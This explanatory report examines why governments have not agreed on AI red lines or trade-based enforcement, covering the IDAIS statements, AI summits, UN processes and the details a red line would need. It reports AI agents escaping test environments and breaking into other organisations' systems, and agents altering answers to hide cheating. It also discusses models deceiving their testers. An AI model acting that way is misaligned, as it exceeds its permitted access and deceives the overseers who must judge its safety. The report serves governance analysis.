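# Why states have not agreed on red lines for advanced AI or on market access conditional on them

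## What are AI red lines and conditional market access?

AI red lines are limits on artificial intelligence that are supposed to hold without exception, whatever the benefit of breaking them. Conditional market access is a proposal to enforce such limits through trade. Only countries whose regulation met an agreed standard could trade in AI products or in the chips needed to make them. Both ideas appear in a March 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI. As of early December 2026, states have reached no global agreement on either.

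### The Beijing statement

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit project, and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, 24 technical and governance experts signed the statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, signed too, as did senior figures at two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu AI and ByteDance. Their text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out five red lines and leaves room for more:

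- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts, as well as making an exact copy.
- Power seeking: an AI system should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: an AI system should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
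- Cyberattacks: an AI system should not be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: an AI system should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The red line on deception protects the other four. Regulators would check for violations of those largely by testing, and a system that could reliably fool its testers would pass even if it crossed them.

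The signatories then described how governments could enforce the list. Each government would first require developers to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. A threshold is a measured point at which a duty begins or a red line counts as crossed. For registration, the signatories suggested measuring either capability or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is only a rough sign of capability, but developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. Registration would show governments what advanced AI was within their borders and give them ways to stop dangerous models from spreading.

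National regulators would also adopt globally aligned requirements. Developers would have to demonstrate, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the red lines. An international audit would determine whether each country's regulations met the global standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result.

This scheme is a form of jurisdictional certification, in which international auditors examine a country's AI rules and their enforcement rather than each company or model. Developers in a country that passed would answer to their own national regulator, but every developer in a country that failed would lose market access, however careful it was. The scheme is attractive because a company would gain little by moving to a country with weak rules if it could not sell abroad what it made there.

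The signatories covered all this in one sentence and did not define "global markets". A country that failed to qualify might lose foreign customers for its AI products or its supply of advanced chips. The term conditional market access covers both, and a working scheme would have to choose between them. The chip version resembles export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. But export controls let a single government set the criteria and decide who may buy, whereas the states participating in conditional market access would agree on the criteria and international auditors would apply them. A country could therefore qualify by changing its rules.

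None of this was binding. Concordia AI pointed out that the signatures from Zhipu AI and ByteDance did not commit either company to any concrete safety measure. The scientists also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to the hosts' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The account does not name the officials or record any promise from them.

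### How a red line differs from ordinary risk regulation

A red line prohibits something regardless of its benefits. Most regulation of dangerous things instead weighs benefits against risks. A medicines regulator, for example, will approve a drug with known side effects if it does enough good, and will ask the manufacturer to reduce the side effects or warn patients about them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) links red lines to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable in themselves and therefore as requiring "prohibition rather than managed mitigation".

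An absolute rule can still be narrow. The Beijing red line on replication does not apply when a human has approved the copying and helped with it, and the one on weapons applies only to a substantial increase in someone's ability. These conditions determine what the rule bans, and within that scope the ban holds whatever the benefits.

Some commitments that people call red lines are closer to ordinary risk regulation than to outright bans. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company that reaches a threshold may continue if its safeguards are good enough. The European Union's AI Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, but allows high-risk applications onto the market under conditions.

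### Use red lines and system red lines

A use red line bans something people do with AI, such as mass surveillance or delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The rule forbids a police force or an army to give an AI system such a task, even if the system is capable of it.

A system red line bans something an AI system does or can do, such as copying itself without human approval or giving a user detailed, practical help with a biological weapon. The developer has to build the system to stay within the limit even when a user tells it to do otherwise.

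The same subject can call for both kinds of rule. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society post on the OECD's AI policy website, illustrates this with surveillance. A use red line would forbid anyone to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public places. A system red line would require an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to refuse to track a user's neighbours, even if the user had a legitimate worry about security. Impersonation can also call for both rules, because a fraudster can direct a system to mimic someone's voice and a chatbot can claim to be human without being asked to.

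The distinction affects when governments enforce the limits. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI wrote that governments would typically enforce limits on use by penalising violators afterwards, as they do with most rules on human conduct. For limits on systems, they also expected design requirements before release, as with other dangerous technologies. According to the OECD-hosted post, the reason for acting early is that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control.

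System red lines can ban an action or, more strictly, the ability to perform it. Suppose a model could copy itself to another computer, but its developer has trained it to refuse. The model complies with a rule against unauthorised copying but breaks a rule against being able to copy itself. The Beijing signatories used both forms. Their lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover abilities, while their line on power seeking covers actions.

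*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where national laws in these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly restrict how people use it. The international debate, by contrast, is largely about what models can do, and about making developers show before release that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

### What the other IDAIS statements contain

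The Beijing meeting, the second of five, added the link to trade. The scientists had already asked for red lines at the first meeting, held near Oxford five months earlier, in October 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, reproduces their text, which called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a line, along with every copy of it. They also wanted mandatory registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives of powerful models.

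IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, produced in Venice in September 2024, adds early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release. The statement also proposes an international body in which national AI safety authorities would work together to develop and audit regulations across jurisdictions. Conditional market access, which the group had recommended in Beijing, appears only as one example of the incentives and penalties that states might use on each other.

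The Venice text also gave far more space to verification, which is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Developers and national regulators can test a model to learn what it can do, but verification has to satisfy a foreign government that the test took place, that the reported result is true and that the promised safeguards are running. The signatories listed independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible methods, and they asked governments and philanthropists to fund the research.

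The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* lists the meeting's three requests: safety assurance from developers, commitments to global, verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Much of this repeated earlier statements. But the scientists had previously described the danger as mostly in the future, and now they wrote that some existing systems were both able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

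The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more urgent. It covers the misuse of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scientists who signed it expected that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility for coordination, and they ask governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and a delay in release. They wanted these levels in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The full text is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

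They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot withdraw them after release. But a delay that ends once defenders have fixed the weak points is a form of risk management. The English text of the London statement does not use the term "red line" or set conditions on market access.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

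Since September 2025, a public campaign has sought support for red lines well beyond this circle of scientists. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both non-profits, manage the campaign, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI helped organise it. More than 200 individuals and 50 organisations backed it at the launch. More than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations have now signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

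Bengio, Hinton and Yao signed again, along with the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Employees of the leading AI companies also signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of organisations, although the Chinese developer Z.ai is.

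The four-paragraph Call urges governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not name the lines. The organisers offer ten examples, six on uses and four on AI behaviour, but endorse none of them because they think scientists and diplomats have to work out the exact definitions together. They also describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree, and only the states can determine what that is. The open list probably also made signatures easier to collect, since someone who worries mainly about autonomous weapons could sign alongside someone who worries mainly about self-replicating software.

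The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six subjects came up every time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Mass surveillance, one of the campaign's examples, is not among them.

The organisers want the red lines enforced through a binding treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Their plan does not include conditional market access, so a government could accept everything in the Call and still reject the Beijing trade condition.

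The organisers' timetable was also more modest than the Call's demand for working red lines by the end of 2026. They envisaged that by then either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement to launch treaty talks.

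## How far have governments got?

Governments have met to discuss AI far more often since 2023 than before, but they have bound themselves to very little. No summit declaration, G7 text or UN process from November 2023 to early December 2026 has produced a system red line that is legally binding on states, or made market access depend on a red line. A binding European treaty on AI comes closest, but it lets each country decide what to ban.

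| Step | Who took part | Is the result binding? | Does it set a red line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | No |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; 16 companies made pledges | No | No, but companies promised to set risk thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Open to countries outside Europe | Yes, for countries that ratify it | No, but each party must consider whether to ban some uses |
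| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China; the US and UK refused | No | No |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | 88 endorsers | No | No |
| G7 summit at Évian, June 2026 | The G7, five partner countries and AI executives | No | No, but leaders promised joint measures against AI-generated child abuse material |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 countries | No | No, but the Secretary-General asked for red lines |
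| UN Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Council members, a scientist and three chief executives | No | No, but the briefing dealt with loss of control |

### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 100 participants. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and keep meeting, but set no limits.

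The Bletchley declaration contained no enforceable guardrails, but some later accounts make it sound stronger than it was. *Global AI Governance Fractures as Nations, States, and Markets Diverge* (2026), a news digest from Aperture Intelligence, describes the summits since then as a retreat from "enforceable guardrails". Those summits instead turned their attention away from safety.

Governments came closest to red lines at the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen AI companies made the voluntary pledge on thresholds, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds for severe risk themselves. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The dangers they listed included a model copying itself without explicit human approval, which the scientists in Beijing had also listed two months earlier. China attended the summit but did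 not sign the ministers' statement.

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. France had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, widened it to more than 1,000 participants and used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, China signed the final statement but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Both are among the countries with the most advanced AI research, and the statement contained no binding commitments.

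India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) interpret the summits' change of name from "safety" to "action" to "impact" as a clear move away from governance and safety, towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. The Delhi summit was open to people without an invitation, and its organisers recorded 600,000 participants. Its themes were "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on, and the influence of middle powers. The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers and contained no binding safety commitments.

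Alanoca and Okolo blame corporate influence for much of this. In Delhi, technology executives attended the main discussions, but the organisers left out civil-society groups and put one panel of critics in a remote room for the last session of the last day. Another explanation is that the summits still depend on informal structures, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host chooses, as Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. A host that wants investment can hold a summit about investment, and nobody is responsible for making the next host finish what the last one began, which is how the thresholds promised in Seoul disappeared.

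A third explanation is that the summits grew to include countries that had no part in building frontier AI, and many of their governments worry more about being left without the technology than about its extreme risks. When the UN asked for views on AI governance in 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first. If that ranking reflects what governments want, a better secretariat would keep safety on the agenda but would not make it their priority.

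Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks, so that a large public summit does not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. The summit series has hosts until 2028, with Geneva next in 2027.

### The G7 at Évian

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that does not include China, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. France invited the leaders of India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. It also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, who discussed regulation with the leaders over a working lunch. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation to the executives unprecedented.

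The leaders at Évian adopted nine declarations. The one most relevant to AI limits, on children, commits the seven governments to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, to systems suited to the user's age, and to a common framework in place of separate national rules. The Beijing scientists wanted the same kind of regulatory alignment for extreme risks, but the leaders applied it to child safety and attached no trade penalty.

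The leaders did less on frontier AI. Their other AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of information about incidents. In May their ministers had updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code for AI developers, but the leaders did not mention it in their texts.

A week later, the United States hosted a separate meeting in Washington on trade in AI. This was a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners joined, bringing the total to 24, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Governments are evidently willing to organise AI trade by club membership. But the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, and members share the aims of secure supply and growth without having to meet any safety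 standard.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments could discuss it. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who both support the Global Call for AI Red Lines, co-chair the 40-member panel.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presented the panel's first findings at the start of July. The panel warned that AI might do catastrophic damage, with or without a malicious person behind it. It estimated that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late.

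The UN's scientific panel did not recommend red lines or any other policy. Its co-chairs decided against recommendations because they thought these would politicise a body whose job is to supply evidence. That decision probably makes the findings easier for rival governments to accept. It also leaves the decision about limits entirely to diplomats.

Diplomats met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first session of the Global Dialogue. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. More than 60 ministers attended. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom in regulation. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

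António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave the delegates four priorities, which IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, summarised as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. His red lines seem to be limits on how AI is used, whereas the Beijing list is about the systems themselves. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a UN News account of the speech, describes the second priority as human rights, under which AI must never entrench discrimination and "humans must decide" in justice, healthcare and policing.

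Guterres did propose one limit on systems, an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under it, no company would allow its AI to generate sexual images of children, and none would release a system accessible to children without specific safety tests and independent oversight. Judging by the pledge and the Évian declaration, governments seem closest to a shared limit on the subject of children's safety. That subject has advanced further than the others from the Global Call's workshops, perhaps because states give up no military or economic advantage by banning sexual images of children.

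Guterres also made an argument similar to the case for a common standard. He said that if countries agree on common tests, measures of risk and rules on who is responsible, "safety travels with the technology", but that if they do not, incompatible rules raise costs and protect nobody. He did not suggest shutting anyone out of a market, and the Dialogue could not have agreed to it because it has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing best practices.

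The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the discussions. The recurring themes CADE picked out are the AI divide between countries, capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. Red lines are not among them. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

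Even specialists disagreed about the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that when officials and experts discussed it two weeks later, several called the result a glass half full. They valued the panel's report for extending the UN's work from capacity-building to safety, and some saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and could not see what would follow.

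### The Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Unlike a summit or dialogue, the Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. France convened the meeting as a briefing, at which members hear from invited speakers. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the speakers were Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

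Real incidents had made the subject urgent. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had played a part in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Bengio told the Council that agents had also changed their answers to hide cheating.

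These events bear directly on the Beijing red lines on autonomous cyberattacks and deception. It is less clear whether the agents crossed either line, because the first covers only attacks that do serious harm and the second only consistent deception. No governments had agreed on how to measure "serious" or "consistent", so the Council had no common rule for judging what had happened.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis. The summer's incidents offer a small test of that idea. They helped bring the heads of two leading AI companies before the Council within about two months, which is fast for the UN. The speakers proposed stricter controls to the members, but a briefing does not commit any state to adopt them.

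### What Stanford's AI100 study concluded

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, led the 12-member panel, which also included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026).

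*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all 12 of the panel's takeaways. In the eleventh, the panel found that governance efforts are fragmented, that states increasingly treat the subject as a matter of national security, and that there is "little international consensus" on the direction governance should take. This disagreement is broader than a lack of red lines. Governments that disagree about what AI governance is for will have trouble even choosing which limits to negotiate.

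An article in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, based on a report in Japan's *Yomiuri*, gave a starker verdict in its headline, *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress", 2026). According to the article, the panel criticised summit declarations for having no legal or normative force and observed that discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits. The panel also thought that rules were possible only if the United States and China cooperated, and it was pessimistic because both treat AI as a contest they have to win.

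The headline is misleading because five years is the interval between AI100 reports, and the summits had been running for only three. The criticism of the declarations is mostly accurate, but "no normative force" is an overstatement if it means that the talks have not influenced anyone's rules.

Other experts share the panel's pessimism about governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July, reports a survey in which foreign policy specialists predicted the state of AI and its governance in 2035. They disagreed about almost everything, but nearly all thought that governments were failing to keep pace. This survey and the AI100 report both collect expert judgement, so they are better evidence of how informed people see the talks than of what the talks have changed.

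*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, also published in November 2026, gives a more positive assessment than the AI100 panel. It credits the major summits with building consensus by establishing principles and mechanisms. One of its examples is a separate series of summits on military AI, which has produced a call to action and a blueprint since 2023. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because this paper counts principles and meetings, while the AI100 panel looked for binding rules and agreement among states.

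### More forums and shared language, but few binding limits

Several new institutions for AI have been created in the three years since Bletchley. Governments have set up national institutes that test advanced models. The UN has its panel and its Dialogue, and a commission of about 44 heads of state, executives and UN officials has worked on access to AI since July 2026. China has founded its own organisation, WAICO. But more forums do not necessarily make agreement easier. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, described "a much more fragmented world" in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* and said that consensus had become much harder to reach.

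Rival governments can also now describe the dangers of AI in similar terms, which they could hardly have done in early 2023. Bengio has led two editions of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. In a discussion recorded by Tanner and colleagues, experts thought that different forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of that review and the UN panel's report. They also noted that the review's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. This shared language helps governments write red lines but does not oblige them to accept any.

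Some states have also agreed on limits that are not binding. The widest agreement came in 2021, before the summits, when the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, a guide to AI policy documents, calls it the only such text that all 194 states have adopted. The recommendation sets red lines for how AI is used, but a state that ignores them breaks no treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, also without a treaty.

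Unlike those texts, the Council of Europe's convention on AI is legally binding. It opened for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join. It requires each party to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each party must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but two countries could reach opposite answers and both comply. The treaty exempts national security and does not specifically address self-replication or the other abilities on the Beijing list.

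The EU's AI Act, which contains binding prohibitions and applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, shows that a group of states can turn red lines into law. But the EU's 27 members already shared a legislature and a court, and the Act sets conditions for products to enter the market but does not certify the countries they come from. In 2026, the EU also delayed some of the Act's less absolute rules, postponing the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

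By December 2026, 37 months after Bletchley, there were still no binding global limits on advanced AI. That is not slow by the standards of arms control treaties, but it is slow compared with the technology. If the UN panel's doubling rate had held throughout those 37 months, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks would have grown about fortyfold at the slower end of the range and about six-hundredfold at the faster end.

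### The Global Call's deadline

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have no agreed red lines to enforce and will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline. The UN Dialogue and the AI summit series will not meet again until 2027. The United States and China agreed in September to hold bilateral talks, the SI Dialogue, but these fall far short of the global agreement proposed in the Call.

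The G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU, is scheduled to hold a leaders' summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. A breakthrough there is unlikely because the United States holds the presidency and chose reducing regulatory burdens as one of its themes for the year.

The organisers set an easier target for the year, which a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement would meet. The experts who met in July doubted that the Assembly would produce anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to an incident caused by an open-weight model. Even a resolution before the new year would only start the negotiations that the Call wanted governments to finish by then.

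## What would a red line have to specify?

Before governments could enforce a red line, they would have to agree on at least ten details, and no existing text settles all ten. They would need to define the system, the banned act or ability, and the threshold. They would have to choose a test and decide how hard testers must try to bring the ability out, who tests, and when. They would also need to agree on exceptions, the consequences of a breach, and who revises the rule.

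The IDAIS Beijing red line rules out any system that could replicate or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two sensible regulators applying it could fill in any of the ten details differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

Suppose a company has built a model, Model A, but has not released it. AI agents that run on Model A write most of the code for its successor, propose experiments and carry them out on the company's chips. Researchers set the general direction. A manager approves every large training run after reading a two-page summary that the agents write. Model A has never copied itself or started a training run without permission.

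### The system, the ability and the threshold

A regulator could define the system as the trained model alone, or as the model together with the software and computers around it. Suppose a red line prohibits systems that can start a training run. A model that only turns text into more text would comply under the narrow definition, but under the wide one it would violate the red line if it were connected to tools and a cluster of chips that let it start a run. The narrow definition is easier to apply because a trained model is a fixed file. The wide one is closer to the source of the danger, but engineers change the surrounding software constantly, so a regulator would have to decide when a change had produced a new system.

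Model A has never copied or improved itself without approval, so it complies with a ban on doing so. But it has access to the cluster and could start an unapproved run, so it breaches the Beijing line, which bans the ability to copy or improve itself without approval.

The regulator must also define "improve". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Model A complies under that definition because people still direct the research. The Beijing signatories counted creating new systems of similar or greater ability as improvement, and Model A does much of that work. The 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the law held in London, included a closed session on red lines with 76 experts from 16 countries. According to The Future Society's *Defining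 and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants discussed a narrower ban, on systems that update their own weights (the numbers that training produces) in real time. Model A's weights never change while it works, so it would comply even if it designed its successor alone.

AI already contributes to AI research at the leading developers, so a ban on any such help would catch all of them. A red line therefore needs a threshold. Anthropic has set one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 sets the threshold at the point where Anthropic observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

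This threshold is more precise than anything governments have discussed, yet informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was more hesitant in its confidential report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that a higher figure was plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate of the speed-up was about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. In a securities filing that autumn, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part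 in its assessment, thought the company had already met it.

If Model A had the same figures, it would pass a rule based on that indicator by 0.03 but fail one that required the developer to rule out a doubling.

A red line on self-replication would also have to specify how much an AI agent must do to cross it. Almost any agent with access to its own files can copy them to another folder, but far fewer could rent a server, install themselves on it and keep paying the bill for a month. Regulators could reasonably call either replication.

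### Testing for the ability

A regulator could test for self-improvement by giving Model A research tasks in a closed environment or by measuring how much it speeds up the company's work. Model A might beat human engineers at the tasks but less than double the company's pace, because researchers still have to wait for chips. It would then cross a red line based on task performance but not one set at a doubling of pace.

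A controlled comparison would be harder to run for AI research than for biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes biology tests in which novices work through a simulated attack with and without a model, and testers compare how often they succeed. A similar test for AI research would require a company to take AI away from some of its own researchers, perhaps for months, and few companies would volunteer.

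Testers also have to decide how much help to give the model. They can give it a plain instruction and count the successes, or they can train it further on the task, supply better tools and allow many attempts. If a model completed a research project in one of ten plain attempts and seven of ten assisted ones, a red line set at five successes in ten would be crossed only in the assisted test. Assisted testing makes sense if the worry is a thief with the time and money to improve the model, or the company's own engineers, who will try to get the most out of it.

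The developer knows its model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside tester is more independent but depends on the developer for access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data and could publish its overall conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

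Government testing does not automatically solve this, because other countries cannot adopt a test they have not seen. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August 2026 but chose not to release it publicly.

The timing of tests is especially hard to specify for this red line. Model A is unreleased, so a rule requiring tests before release does not yet apply to it, but a rule requiring tests before the company uses a model for research would already have applied. Testing before research use fits the danger better, because self-improvement would begin inside a company. Leading developers also have internal models well ahead of their products. On Anthropic's index of combined benchmark scores, an internal model from November 2026 scored 186.3, while the company's best released model scored 179.4.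 These figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Anthropic's published data by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

Anthropic has started to treat internal use as a separate step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. This gives testers time, but 14 days is short for studying how much a model speeds up research.

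### Exceptions, breaches and revisions

The Beijing text already contains the main exception, which allows the improvement if a human approves it and assists with it. Model A's manager signs every request. If a signature is enough, the company complies. If the manager has to understand what the agents changed and be able to refuse, a two-page summary by the same agents is probably not enough. Participants at the Athens Roundtable raised this problem about weapons, and thought it would always be difficult to verify whether a human was doing more than rubber-stamping a machine's decision. "Assistance" is also unclear, because the company could argue that it assists by supplying the chips.

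The penalty determines what happens to Model A once everyone agrees that it has crossed the line. The scientists who met near Oxford in 2023 wanted immediate shutdown. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as published in 2025, requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet its highest standard. Model A could therefore return under OpenAI's rule, but not under the Oxford one. A harsh penalty also affects the earlier steps, because testers will come under heavy pressure not to find a breach if that means switching off a model that the company's engineers rely on every day.

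The rule will also have to change, so a red line must specify who can change it. Suppose that after a serious incident, a technical committee wants to lower the threshold from a factor of 2 to 1.5. If the committee can decide alone, Model A, at 1.97, is now in breach. If every member state must consent, one objection keeps the threshold at 2 and Model A remains legal.

Small revisions can matter when a company makes them alone. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy compared progress with the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. The current version uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the period and measure are the same, the fastest rate cannot be lower than the average, so the change would make the line harder to cross. There may be good scientific reasons for the change, but if a treaty left the baseline to developers, they could move the limit without governments'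 agreement.

### What existing attempts settle and leave blank

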